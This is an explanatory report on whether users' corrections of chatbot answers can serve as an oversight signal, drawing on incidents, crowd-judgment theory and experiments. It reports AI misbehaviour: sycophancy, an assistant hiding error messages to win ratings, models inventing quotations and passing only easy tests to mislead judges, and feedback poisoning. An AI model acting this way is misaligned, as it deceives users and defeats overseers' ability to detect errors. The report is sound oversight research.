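# Can User Corrections Serve as an Oversight Signal for Deployed AI Models?

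## What user corrections are and what oversight requires of them

A user correction is a user's statement that an AI model's output is wrong, with or without the right answer. Users make corrections during conversations with chatbots, and developers collect some of them, alongside ratings and complaints. Corrections matter for AI safety because a developer can check only a small fraction of a popular model's output. Users see far more of it, and they know things about their own trade, town or family that the developer does not. Whether their corrections are reliable enough to use is an open question, and much depends on the use. A correction can prompt someone to review the output, or it can serve as a reward that changes the model whether or not anyone reviews it.

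### From a wrong answer to a fix

In September 2026, a content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It answered three, and Husk told it the right answer is four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that ChatGPT then spelled the word out, including all four e's, and still answered three. A video of the exchange went viral, and an OpenAI employee publicly told Husk that voice mode was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand a question to a stronger model but had not done so here. When Husk asked why a user's pushback would not trigger the handover, the employee called that a "good point".

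For a correction to change anything, someone has to notice the error and report it, and the developer has to collect the report, combine it with others and act. The error in this case was easy to notice because anyone can count letters, but a wrong drug dose would be harder to notice. Husk reported the error twice, once to the chatbot and once in a public post, and only the post is known to have reached OpenAI. Most users have no audience, so they depend on a feedback button or on the company reviewing its chat logs.

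Aggregation means working out whether a bad reply is a one-off or part of a pattern. Here a pattern was already on record. *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that Husk had asked GPT-Live-1 the same question on the day of its release in July and got the answer two. So the fault had lasted at least two months, with a different wrong number each time. As for action, the useful lesson for OpenAI was probably the missing handover rather than the letter count. Husk supplied the symptom, but only people who knew how the product passes questions between models could have diagnosed the cause.

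*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. By this definition Husk was not overseeing the model, because nobody had assigned Husk the job and Husk had no power to change the model. Husk did produce an oversight signal, meaning information that shows those responsible for a model when it has behaved wrongly. In the paper's framework, someone who catches a bad output but cannot fix its cause can report it to the developers, who watch behaviour in aggregate and can retrain or redesign the system. The paper treats monitoring as a problem of signal detection, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence justifies intervening. Overseers fail if the cues are hidden, late or easy to misread.

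User corrections are part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which is how to keep supervision reliable as models do more work, and harder work, than people can check directly. Corrections look promising for handling the amount of work, since every new user is also a potential checker. They look less promising for harder work, since people often ask a model a question because they do not know the answer, and then they cannot correct it.

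### Kinds of feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating or report, such as a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is a judgment inferred from what the user says or does next, such as rephrasing the question. Husk's "No, it's four" is a user correction, but for OpenAI it is implicit feedback, because Husk was talking to the chatbot and OpenAI would have to infer the judgment from the conversation.

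The standard taxonomy of such remarks comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), which uses "explicit" differently, for any remark that openly refers to the quality of the answer. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models, and sorted the feedback into five categories.

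| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Correction with the answer | Points out the error and supplies information for fixing it | "No. I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Correction without the answer | Points out the error and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have contained, or for confirmation | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
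| Praise | Thanks the model or confirms that it did well | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The 101 cases came from 77 of the 223 conversations left after filtering out other languages and offensive material. Only 31 are outright statements that the model was wrong, and the rest take interpretation. A user who rewords a request may have received a bad answer or asked a bad question, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues read requests for clarification as a sign that the reply was heading in the right direction. A second annotator went over the first 100 conversations, and the two annotators agreed on whether feedback was present with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That level of agreement is decent but leaves room for dispute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also dropped a category from an earlier taxonomy, for users who ignore an error and carry on, because it contains no feedback,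 though these silent cases matter a great deal for oversight.

Correction differs from approval because a user who corrects an answer makes a claim about the world that a third party can check. For example, anyone can count the letters in "seventeen" and confirm that it has four e's. A thumbs-up means that the user liked the answer, and people can sincerely like a false answer. A thumbs-down can mean either "this is wrong" or "I don't want this".

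Even remarks worded as corrections can be preferences. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. The recipe was not wrong, since the user had never asked for a vegan one. They used a language model to sort feedback from real chats, and it classified only 47.9% of the cases as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of those classifications. So roughly half of what looks like criticism of the model concerns one person's wishes, and a developer would be mistaken to apply it to everybody.

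### Three uses of a correction

The most modest use of a correction is to repair the answer it concerns. In the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, two models revised faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the larger model addressed the complaint in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it, while the smaller model went from 26% to 53%. But another language model did the scoring, and it checked only whether the revision addressed the complaint, so a revision that gave in to a mistaken user would count as a success. Its agreement with human annotators on these chats was also poor, with a kappa of 0.24.

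The same study has firmer evidence from answers in which a model had introduced deliberate faults, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. The researchers knew what each fault was, and the scoring matched human judgment well (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised the repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller, which is good evidence that true corrections help. But the feedback in this part was simulated and always aimed at a real fault, so the results don't show what happens when a correction is false.

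The researchers also took the broken answers that the larger model had repaired only with feedback, and asked an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, to choose between the repaired and unrepaired versions. It chose the repaired version just 54.6% of the time. At least in these cases, developers who relied on an automated grader instead of users would often have missed something that users' corrections contained.

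The effect of such a repair normally ends with the conversation. It can last longer for the user who made it, but it doesn't benefit other users. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), ChatGPT users have been able to see which stored memories shaped a reply and correct them since May 2026.

Corrections can have a wider effect when they flag a fault for investigation. The best-documented example began in November 2025, when users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar and OpenAI began looking into the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked for the word to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word had risen 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not seem alarming at the time. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed the word much more often, and a second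 analysis traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The scoring rule OpenAI had used to train that personality favoured answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and also removed the scoring rule and filtered the training data.

The users who first complained only had to say that the tone was off. Investigators then identified the fault, which took about four months. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it ended up with the same habit.

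OpenAI also tests new models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, after removing identifying details. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports that, with web access, the new model produced 22.5% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) on this test than earlier models, and 9.6% fewer without it. Later versions of the test, including the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), measure whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged.

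OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. Perhaps errors that users report get fixed sooner than errors they miss. The test may also favor new models, since it consists of mistakes that older models are known to have made, and a different model may avoid a particular mistake by chance. The conversations are unusually error-prone by design, and OpenAI warns against reading the results as ChatGPT's everyday error rate.

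The third use is training, which can change the model for everyone. Training with a reward gives each output a score and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Preference tuning trains a model to produce more of the outputs people rated well and fewer of those they rated badly. With either method, a user's correction counts against the answer it was aimed at, and no one has to read the correction first.

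The goblins also show how a small bias in a score can spread. OpenAI applied the faulty reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI designed that reward itself, but the mechanism does not depend on who supplies the score, so a bias in users' ratings could presumably spread in the same way. The bias that worries people most is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their own interests, which became a public scandal with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

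### Five tests of a correction signal

Coverage is the share of a model's errors that users flag. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors. To measure either one, a developer needs ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the users and the model.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 20,000 are wrong. Users notice 10% of the errors, or 2,000, and report 5% of those, which gives 100 true reports. They also report 0.05% of the 980,000 correct answers, or 490, because they misremember something or dislike what they read. Coverage is therefore 100 out of 20,000, or 0.5%, and precision is 100 out of 590, or about 17%.

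Despite those low numbers, the reports are reasonably good for flagging errors. A reviewer who opened all 590 reported answers would find 100 errors, compared with about 12 in 590 answers chosen at random. The same reports would make a very poor reward signal, since five out of six would penalise a correct answer. Precision also falls as the model improves. If errors halved to 10,000 and users' reporting habits stayed the same, true reports would fall to 50 and false ones would rise slightly to 495, reducing precision to about 9%.

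Delay is the time from an error to a usable flag or a displayed correction, and it depends partly on coverage. If the developer in the example waits for five matching reports before investigating a fault, the model will on average have given about 1,000 wrong answers of that kind by the time the fifth arrives. A common fault will produce five reports quickly, but one that appears in 40 of the million answers has less than a one in five chance of producing any.

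Waiting for matching reports makes sense only if each reporter noticed the error independently. If five people complain about "seventeen" after watching Husk's video, their complaints are closer to one report than five. Agreement is also weak evidence when people share a misconception or a political loyalty, even if they have never met. Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write and rate corrections to posts, deals with this by favouring notes that people who usually disagree find helpful.

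The remaining test is resistance to manipulation. Feedback poisoning means giving dishonest feedback to change a model trained on it, and it takes little effort when few users file reports. In the example, the million answers drew 590 reports, so an attacker who filed 600 would have filed more than everyone else combined.

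## Theory: when many partial judgments add up to a reliable one

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge exists only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the heads of separate people. He meant practical knowledge of time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. He conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge. If the argument carries over to AI models, users' corrections should be most valuable on local and recent facts, such as a shop closing last week, and least valuable on scientific subjects such as chemistry.

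Hayek also doubted that anyone could send this knowledge to the centre. Statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter, so he wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". In a tally of thumbs-downs, a pharmacist who spotted a wrong dose likewise counts the same as someone who disliked the tone. Hayek's alternative was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. User feedback has no equivalent, because users lose nothing by filing a false correction, whereas traders lose money when they act on a false belief.

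Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI weakens both obstacles to centralisation. It turns local know-how into data that a headquarters can store and copy, and it lets the headquarters process far more of that data. In their model a headquarters oversees N sites but can process information from only C of them. Central ownership is certain to create more value than local ownership if

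λ > (N/C) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)),

where λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could earn alone. With 100 sites and α at 0.5, λ has to exceed about 15 if the headquarters can process 10 sites, but only about 1.5 if it can process all of them. Much of their early evidence comes from retail, where Walmart's head office, rather than store managers, came to decide what each shop stocks.

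This mostly favours user corrections as an oversight signal. A language model can read a million complaints in full, so the developer doesn't have to reduce them to a count. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that people still do better in a long tail of rare situations where AI systems have little data, though they expect that advantage to shrink. Few users are in a position to object in these situations, so the developer would have to recognise a good complaint on its merits even if it is the only one.

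### Majorities and shared mistakes

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes how the reliability of a majority vote depends on the number of people judging the same answer. It assumes that they choose between two options and that each person is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

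To see why, we can add two voters to a group with an odd number of members. The new voters change the result only if the majority led by one vote and both of them vote against it. A majority with a one-vote lead is right with probability p, so in that case the new voters correct a wrong majority with probability (1−p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1−p)². The correction is more likely whenever p exceeds one half.

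If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and the majority of 101 only about 2%. So adding users makes the majority more reliable on questions that most people can answer, such as how many letters a word has, and less reliable on questions where most people believe a myth.

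Independence is the weaker of the theorem's assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated", and a standard formula shows how much the violation costs. If the errors of any two people correlate at r, the average of n judgments is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n−1)r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 people count as 1,000/100.9, or about 10. A million people also count as about 10, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority of those 1,000 will be right roughly three quarters of the time, whereas 1,000 independent people would almost never get it wrong. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 would raise the effective number to about 91, which no amount of recruiting could achieve at 0.1.

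Users of the same AI model have an unusual reason to make the same mistakes. They all read the model's explanation, often a confident one, before judging whether it is right. A persuasive but false explanation will mislead many of them in the same direction.

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a more modest theorem, by which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. In *Jury Theorems*, a chapter for a Routledge handbook, they also argue that independence and competence are in tension. People may be right more often than not across many questions, but then their errors cluster on the same hard questions and so aren't independent. If we consider only one question, their errors may be close to independent, but there are some questions that most people get wrong.

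### Finding the truth when most people miss it

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight people by reliability without knowing the right answers in advance. The method first treats the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct. It then estimates how often each person errs by that standard, recomputes the answers with more weight on people who err less, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. For two equally likely options, the ideal weight for someone who is right with probability p is log(p/(1−p)). That weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one person at 90% can outvote five people at 60% who all choose the other option.

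The method can recover the truth on a question most people get wrong, but only because the majority does well enough on other questions to show who is reliable. If a misconception affects the whole set of questions, the people who share it will look like the best judges. The method also assumes that people's error rates are steady, that their errors are independent given the true answer, and that they answer enough of the same questions to be compared. A user who presses thumbs-down once a month provides almost no data for estimating their reliability.

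Drazen Prelec of MIT took a different approach, which can work on a single question. In the version he published with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy in 2017, people answer the question and also predict how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common, so they too predict many wrong answers. Suppose 65% of people say yes, but the average prediction was that 80% would. "No" then has 35% of the answers, more than the predicted 20%, so the method picks "no".

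Prelec's 2004 Bayesian truth serum rewards people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Under its assumptions, answering honestly is the best strategy as long as others are honest too. Both methods assume that people start from shared background beliefs and draw sensible conclusions about what others think. The 2017 rule fails if nobody knows the truth, or if those who know it don't realise that others are mistaken. Both methods also require a second question, about other people's answers, and a thumbs-down button doesn't collect that information.

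### Experts who can only rule answers out

All these methods assume that people can give an answer. On hard questions that span several fields, a specialist may know only that a particular answer is wrong. For example, a cardiologist can often rule out heart disease without knowing the correct diagnosis. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such negative judgments alone.

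Suppose each question has K options and an expert has ruled out one wrong option, with every wrong option equally likely to be the one. Let A be the model's accuracy and m the match rate, meaning the share of questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option. When the model is right it never matches, because the ruled-out option is wrong. When the model errs, which happens with probability 1−A, it has chosen one of K−1 wrong options, and the chance that the expert ruled out that one is 1/(K−1). So m = (1−A)/(K−1), which rearranges to

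A = 1 − (K−1)m.

With four options and a match rate of 10%, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. As a check, a model with 70% accuracy makes 300 errors on 1,000 questions, and a third of those, or 100, will fall on the ruled-out option. Counting every answer that avoids the ruled-out option as correct would put accuracy at 90%, which is 20 points too high.

Estimates from negative judgments are less precise, so matching the precision of n full answers takes n × (1 + (K−2)/A) negative judgments. That is about 3.9 per full answer in the example above, but 71 if there are 16 options and the model is right only 20% of the time.

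The equal-likelihood assumption is the one most likely to fail, and Yin and colleagues design their procedure to satisfy it. They pick one of K specialists at random, each responsible for one option, and ask whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. A yes gives the full answer, and a no rules out a random wrong option. If the experts chose which option to rule out, the estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose there are four options and the experts prefer to rule out plausible wrong ones, which the model also tends to choose, so that half its errors match the ruled-out option instead of the expected third. A model with 70% accuracy would then have a match rate of 15% and an estimated accuracy of 55%. If the experts ruled out only absurd options, almost any model would have an estimated accuracy near 100%, because it would rarely choose those options.

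The derivation also assumes that experts never rule out the right answer. If 5% of their rulings excluded it, the match rate in the example would rise from 10% to 13%, and the estimate would fall to 61%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts can be biased or unsure and point to variants of the method for such cases.

Ordinary user corrections break the equal-likelihood assumption. A user who objects to a chatbot's answer always rules out the answer the model gave, so the match rate is 100% and, with four options, the formula gives an accuracy of minus 200%. To use the method, a developer would have to choose the questions and put them to suitable users without regard to the model's answers. That would mean running a separate survey instead of collecting complaints, which might be well worth doing.

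Yin and colleagues generated the negative judgments from the answer keys of existing tests rather than collecting them from human experts, so the experiments test the statistics but not how well specialists would do. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options, a small OpenAI model was right 78.0% of the time. Estimates from 300 negative judgments averaged 77.0% over three runs, but had a standard deviation of 12.5 points between runs, compared with 1.7 for 300 full answers. Combining the two kinds of evidence, with more weight on the more precise, worked best. Across five test conditions, the combined estimate differed from the model's accuracy on the whole test by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for full answers alone.

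On medical abstracts, negative judgments alone gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, near the 70.4% from full answers. Sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries was much harder. On the smaller version of that test, the estimate from negative judgments alone was 10.8%, with a standard error of about 16 points, which makes it close to worthless.

The last experiment used negative judgments to improve a system. Two search programs tried different ways of organising a model's work, such as drafting several answers and then choosing among them, and kept the designs that scored best. On three tests, these designs beat those that people had built by hand. The model stayed the same, so this is weaker evidence about training than it may sound.

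On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one search program reached 47.2% when it scored designs by the raw share of ruled-out options they avoided, and 42.4% when it used the corrected estimate. The correction only rescales the raw score and leaves the ranking of designs unchanged, so a gap that large suggests that luck played a considerable part in the search, though Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the corrected estimate's greater variance.

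### Feedback follows what people believe happened

Unlike a specialist who has seen the answer they rule out, a user often sees only part of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which reads web pages that the user never sees. The user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down anyway, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows training on that feedback. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns a reward from people's judgments and trains the model to increase it. Standard RLHF assumes that people are judging what happened, when they are actually judging what they believe happened.

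Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 because it is harder to fix, and an installation the assistant never attempted at 0. The user sees no error message and thinks there is a 10% chance that the silence conceals a failure. The user therefore values silence at 0.1 × −6 = −0.6, far better than the −5 for an honest error message. Training on those ratings teaches the assistant to hide its failures. The user would rate an honest error message above silence only if they thought the chance of a concealed failure was greater than five in six.

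Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the same events always look the same to the evaluator. They compare a model that gets the best possible feedback, but falls short of the best possible behaviour by the evaluator's true values, with one that behaves best but does not get the best feedback. The first model must lead the evaluator to overestimate its work more than the second does (deceptive inflation), give up some true value to make its good work more visible (overjustification), or both. For example, an assistant might overjustify by printing a long log that the user doesn't want in order to prove that an installation succeeded. More users would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited feedback.

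As a remedy, Lang and colleagues consider modelling the evaluator's beliefs and crediting each rating to the event the evaluator had in mind. In four small simulations with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour. The version that modelled beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, different sets of values would have produced identical feedback, so no amount of feedback could have distinguished between them.

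Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a simpler example. An evaluator rates pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. If the evaluator never notices a hole in any piece, the ratings are consistent with any opinion of security holes, even a favorable one. But suppose the evaluator also rates a second piece that is identical in every respect they care about, and this time notices the hole. If the first piece is rated 5 and the second −5, the learner can infer that the evaluator takes off 10 points for a hole they notice, and that the first piece deserves −5 as well.

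This result is attractive for user corrections because a few people who notice a type of error could show how much it matters wherever others miss it. But the learner has to know which pieces of code contain holes and which holes the evaluator noticed, and a developer who already knew which code had holes would need users less. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal representations to stand in for people's beliefs, but they call the proposal preliminary and did not test it.

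### Public posts and private chats

Jury theorems and reliability weights require several people to judge the same thing. On X, thousands of people can see the same post, and many volunteers can rate the same Community Note, so the bridging algorithm can look for agreement between people who usually disagree. A chatbot's answer normally has only one reader. If that reader objects, the developer has a single vote from someone whose reliability it probably doesn't know, and it can't aggregate votes until it groups similar conversations.

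Deciding which chats count as similar is difficult. A developer who grouped chats by the answer given would treat ChatGPT's two different miscounts of the e's in "seventeen" as separate faults. Grouping by question would put them together, but it would also mix complaints about wrong answers with mistaken complaints about right ones.

Even in a well-made group of chats, users who don't object to an answer can't be counted as votes for it. Suppose 1,000 people receive much the same answer and 20 object. If the answer is false, some of the other 980 will have believed it, and others will have noticed the error and closed the window. The 20 objections mean little until the developer knows how often users object to correct answers of the same kind. If that happens 0.5% of the time, a correct answer would draw about 5 objections in 1,000 chats, and 20 would be a good reason for someone to check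 the answer.

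## Experiments on whether people notice wrong answers

The value of a complaint depends on how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can measure this by determining which news stories, AI answers or computer programs in a set are correct, then asking other people to judge them.

### Lay crowds and fact-checkers

The most encouraging result comes from *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), which recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant rated the accuracy of 20 news articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. The articles came from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had selected, largely because they looked misleading or were spreading fast. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207.

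The three fact-checkers often disagreed. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, and all three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49.3% of articles. The average rating from a politically balanced group of eight laypeople, who were told who had published the article, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than 0.62.

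This comparison makes the crowd look slightly better than it was, because averaging three fact-checkers' ratings cancels out some of their individual errors and makes the average easier to predict than any one fact-checker's ratings. If fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62, a fourth fact-checker of the same quality should correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.72. So 22 laypeople did slightly worse than one more fact-checker probably would have. That is still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article and did no research, and ten such ratings cost only about $0.90.

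When the fact-checkers were unanimous, a crowd of about 26 people would rate a random true article above a random untrue one at least 90% of the time, but when the fact-checkers disagreed, the figure fell to between 74% and 78%. Allen and colleagues warn that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well, so a single chatbot user's verdict deserves much less trust than a crowd's.

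*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reports a less encouraging result with fresh news. Every day, the researchers collected popular articles from low-quality websites and sent each one to professional fact-checkers and about 90 American adults, all of whom had to respond within 72 hours of publication. The study produced 12,883 lay evaluations of 135 articles. The benchmark was how often one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict among the others.

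Sanderson and Tucker (2021) report in *A Modest Ox* that simple votes by random or politically balanced crowds scored below 63%, compared with 72.8% for the fact-checkers. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, close to the fact-checkers' 69.4% on the same articles.

Sanderson and Tucker suggest that the choice of articles could explain much of the gap between the studies. All the articles in their study came from sites known to publish false stories, while Facebook's selection included mainstream outlets. In unpublished work, they found that people judge mainstream news considerably better. Many of Facebook's articles were also months or years old, so the truth about them was well established. Godel's participants also read full articles instead of headlines. Because the studies differed in all these ways,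 comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered.

The result on fresh news narrows the expectation drawn from Hayek, because recent facts are not always local. Someone who reads about a distant event on the day it happens has no special knowledge of it, and may judge it less accurately than they would a month later.

### Answers that persuade

Developers train AI models on human approval, which could make the models' remaining errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge answers a model gave before and after such training.

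In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the story but had only three minutes per question, and the average story takes about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct judgments.

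Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, while the model's accuracy barely changed.

| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments that resembled ones people had believed in a similar task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Answers of the kind chatbot users generally prefer | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
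| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' comments helped explain how this happened. On the reading task, the trained model invented quotations or picked misleading ones. On the programming task, it wrote programs that passed the judges' tests but failed harder ones. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple.

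In the first reading version, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from random guessing. By Condorcet's theorem, adding more such judges would not have helped.

Later work has undercut the claim that ordinary training caused the change. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut the stories off very early. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the text the model was given during training did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which stands in for human raters during training, was not given the story at all. Under this setup, the model being trained could still learn to make its answers sound convincing, but it could not learn to answer correctly.

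Chandna and colleagues reran the second reading version with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model raising its score at the expense of accuracy. When they used the cut stories with the newer model, accuracy was near chance, but they still did not see the problem. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or on other details of the setup. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human judges.

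So the 2024 experiment is now weak evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead. It is still useful evidence about people, because human judges read those answers and approved up to 70% of the wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising a model for feedback gives it an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. A user who can't check an answer is in much the same position as the reward model that wasn't given the story.

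### Answers that flatter

The judges in Wen's study wanted to find the truth, but people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel may prefer to hear that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

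The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat with either a sycophantic model or one the researchers had adjusted to be non-sycophantic.

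After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point (25%) higher than the other group on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where the sense of being right was 43% to 62% higher. Believing that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference.

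Participants also rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, or roughly half a point out of seven, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers two of the three experiments. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

The live chats have no ground truth, since the researchers heard only one side of each conflict and some participants may have been in the right. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. But the imagined dilemmas do have an outside verdict, and their results were in the same direction. This is a problem for an oversight signal because people rated the flattering answer higher, and it also made them less likely to think they were at fault, which they would have needed to recognize in order to object.

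### Combining people with an AI fact-checker

If people miss many errors by themselves, another AI model may be able to help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and used high-quality human ratings to establish which were accurate. They also had 475 people recruited online check the sentences, with the option to search the web. Individually, these people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

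Combining the AI checker with people worked better because people did better than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

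That is a net gain of about 30 sentences. The researchers picked the 62% cutoff because it worked well on this same set, so the gain might be smaller on new material, though a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone. A developer could sort complaints the same way, starting with those about answers that an automated checker rates with low confidence. This would work less well for facts that no website records, because the checker could be wrong with high confidence when the user is right.

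Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. They divided participants into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and gave nine of them different parts of the AI checker's output. Only one version significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the checker's search results and quoted website passages, without its reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower accuracy, as people scored 64.0% with it and 61.5% without help.

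Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them more when the AI was right, with accuracy as high as 86%. But they relied on it too much, and when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than they would have alone. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score did the same harm. In another version, people read two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which neither helped nor hurt them much.

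A larger group with access to the evidence raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, individuals working without assistance were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and giving people the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

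When a user objects to an answer, a chatbot that explains its reasons and repeats its conclusion gives the kind of help that led these participants to accept errors. Linking to the relevant passage would probably be safer.

### Supervising agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and their work is harder to check because the user often sees only a summary of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

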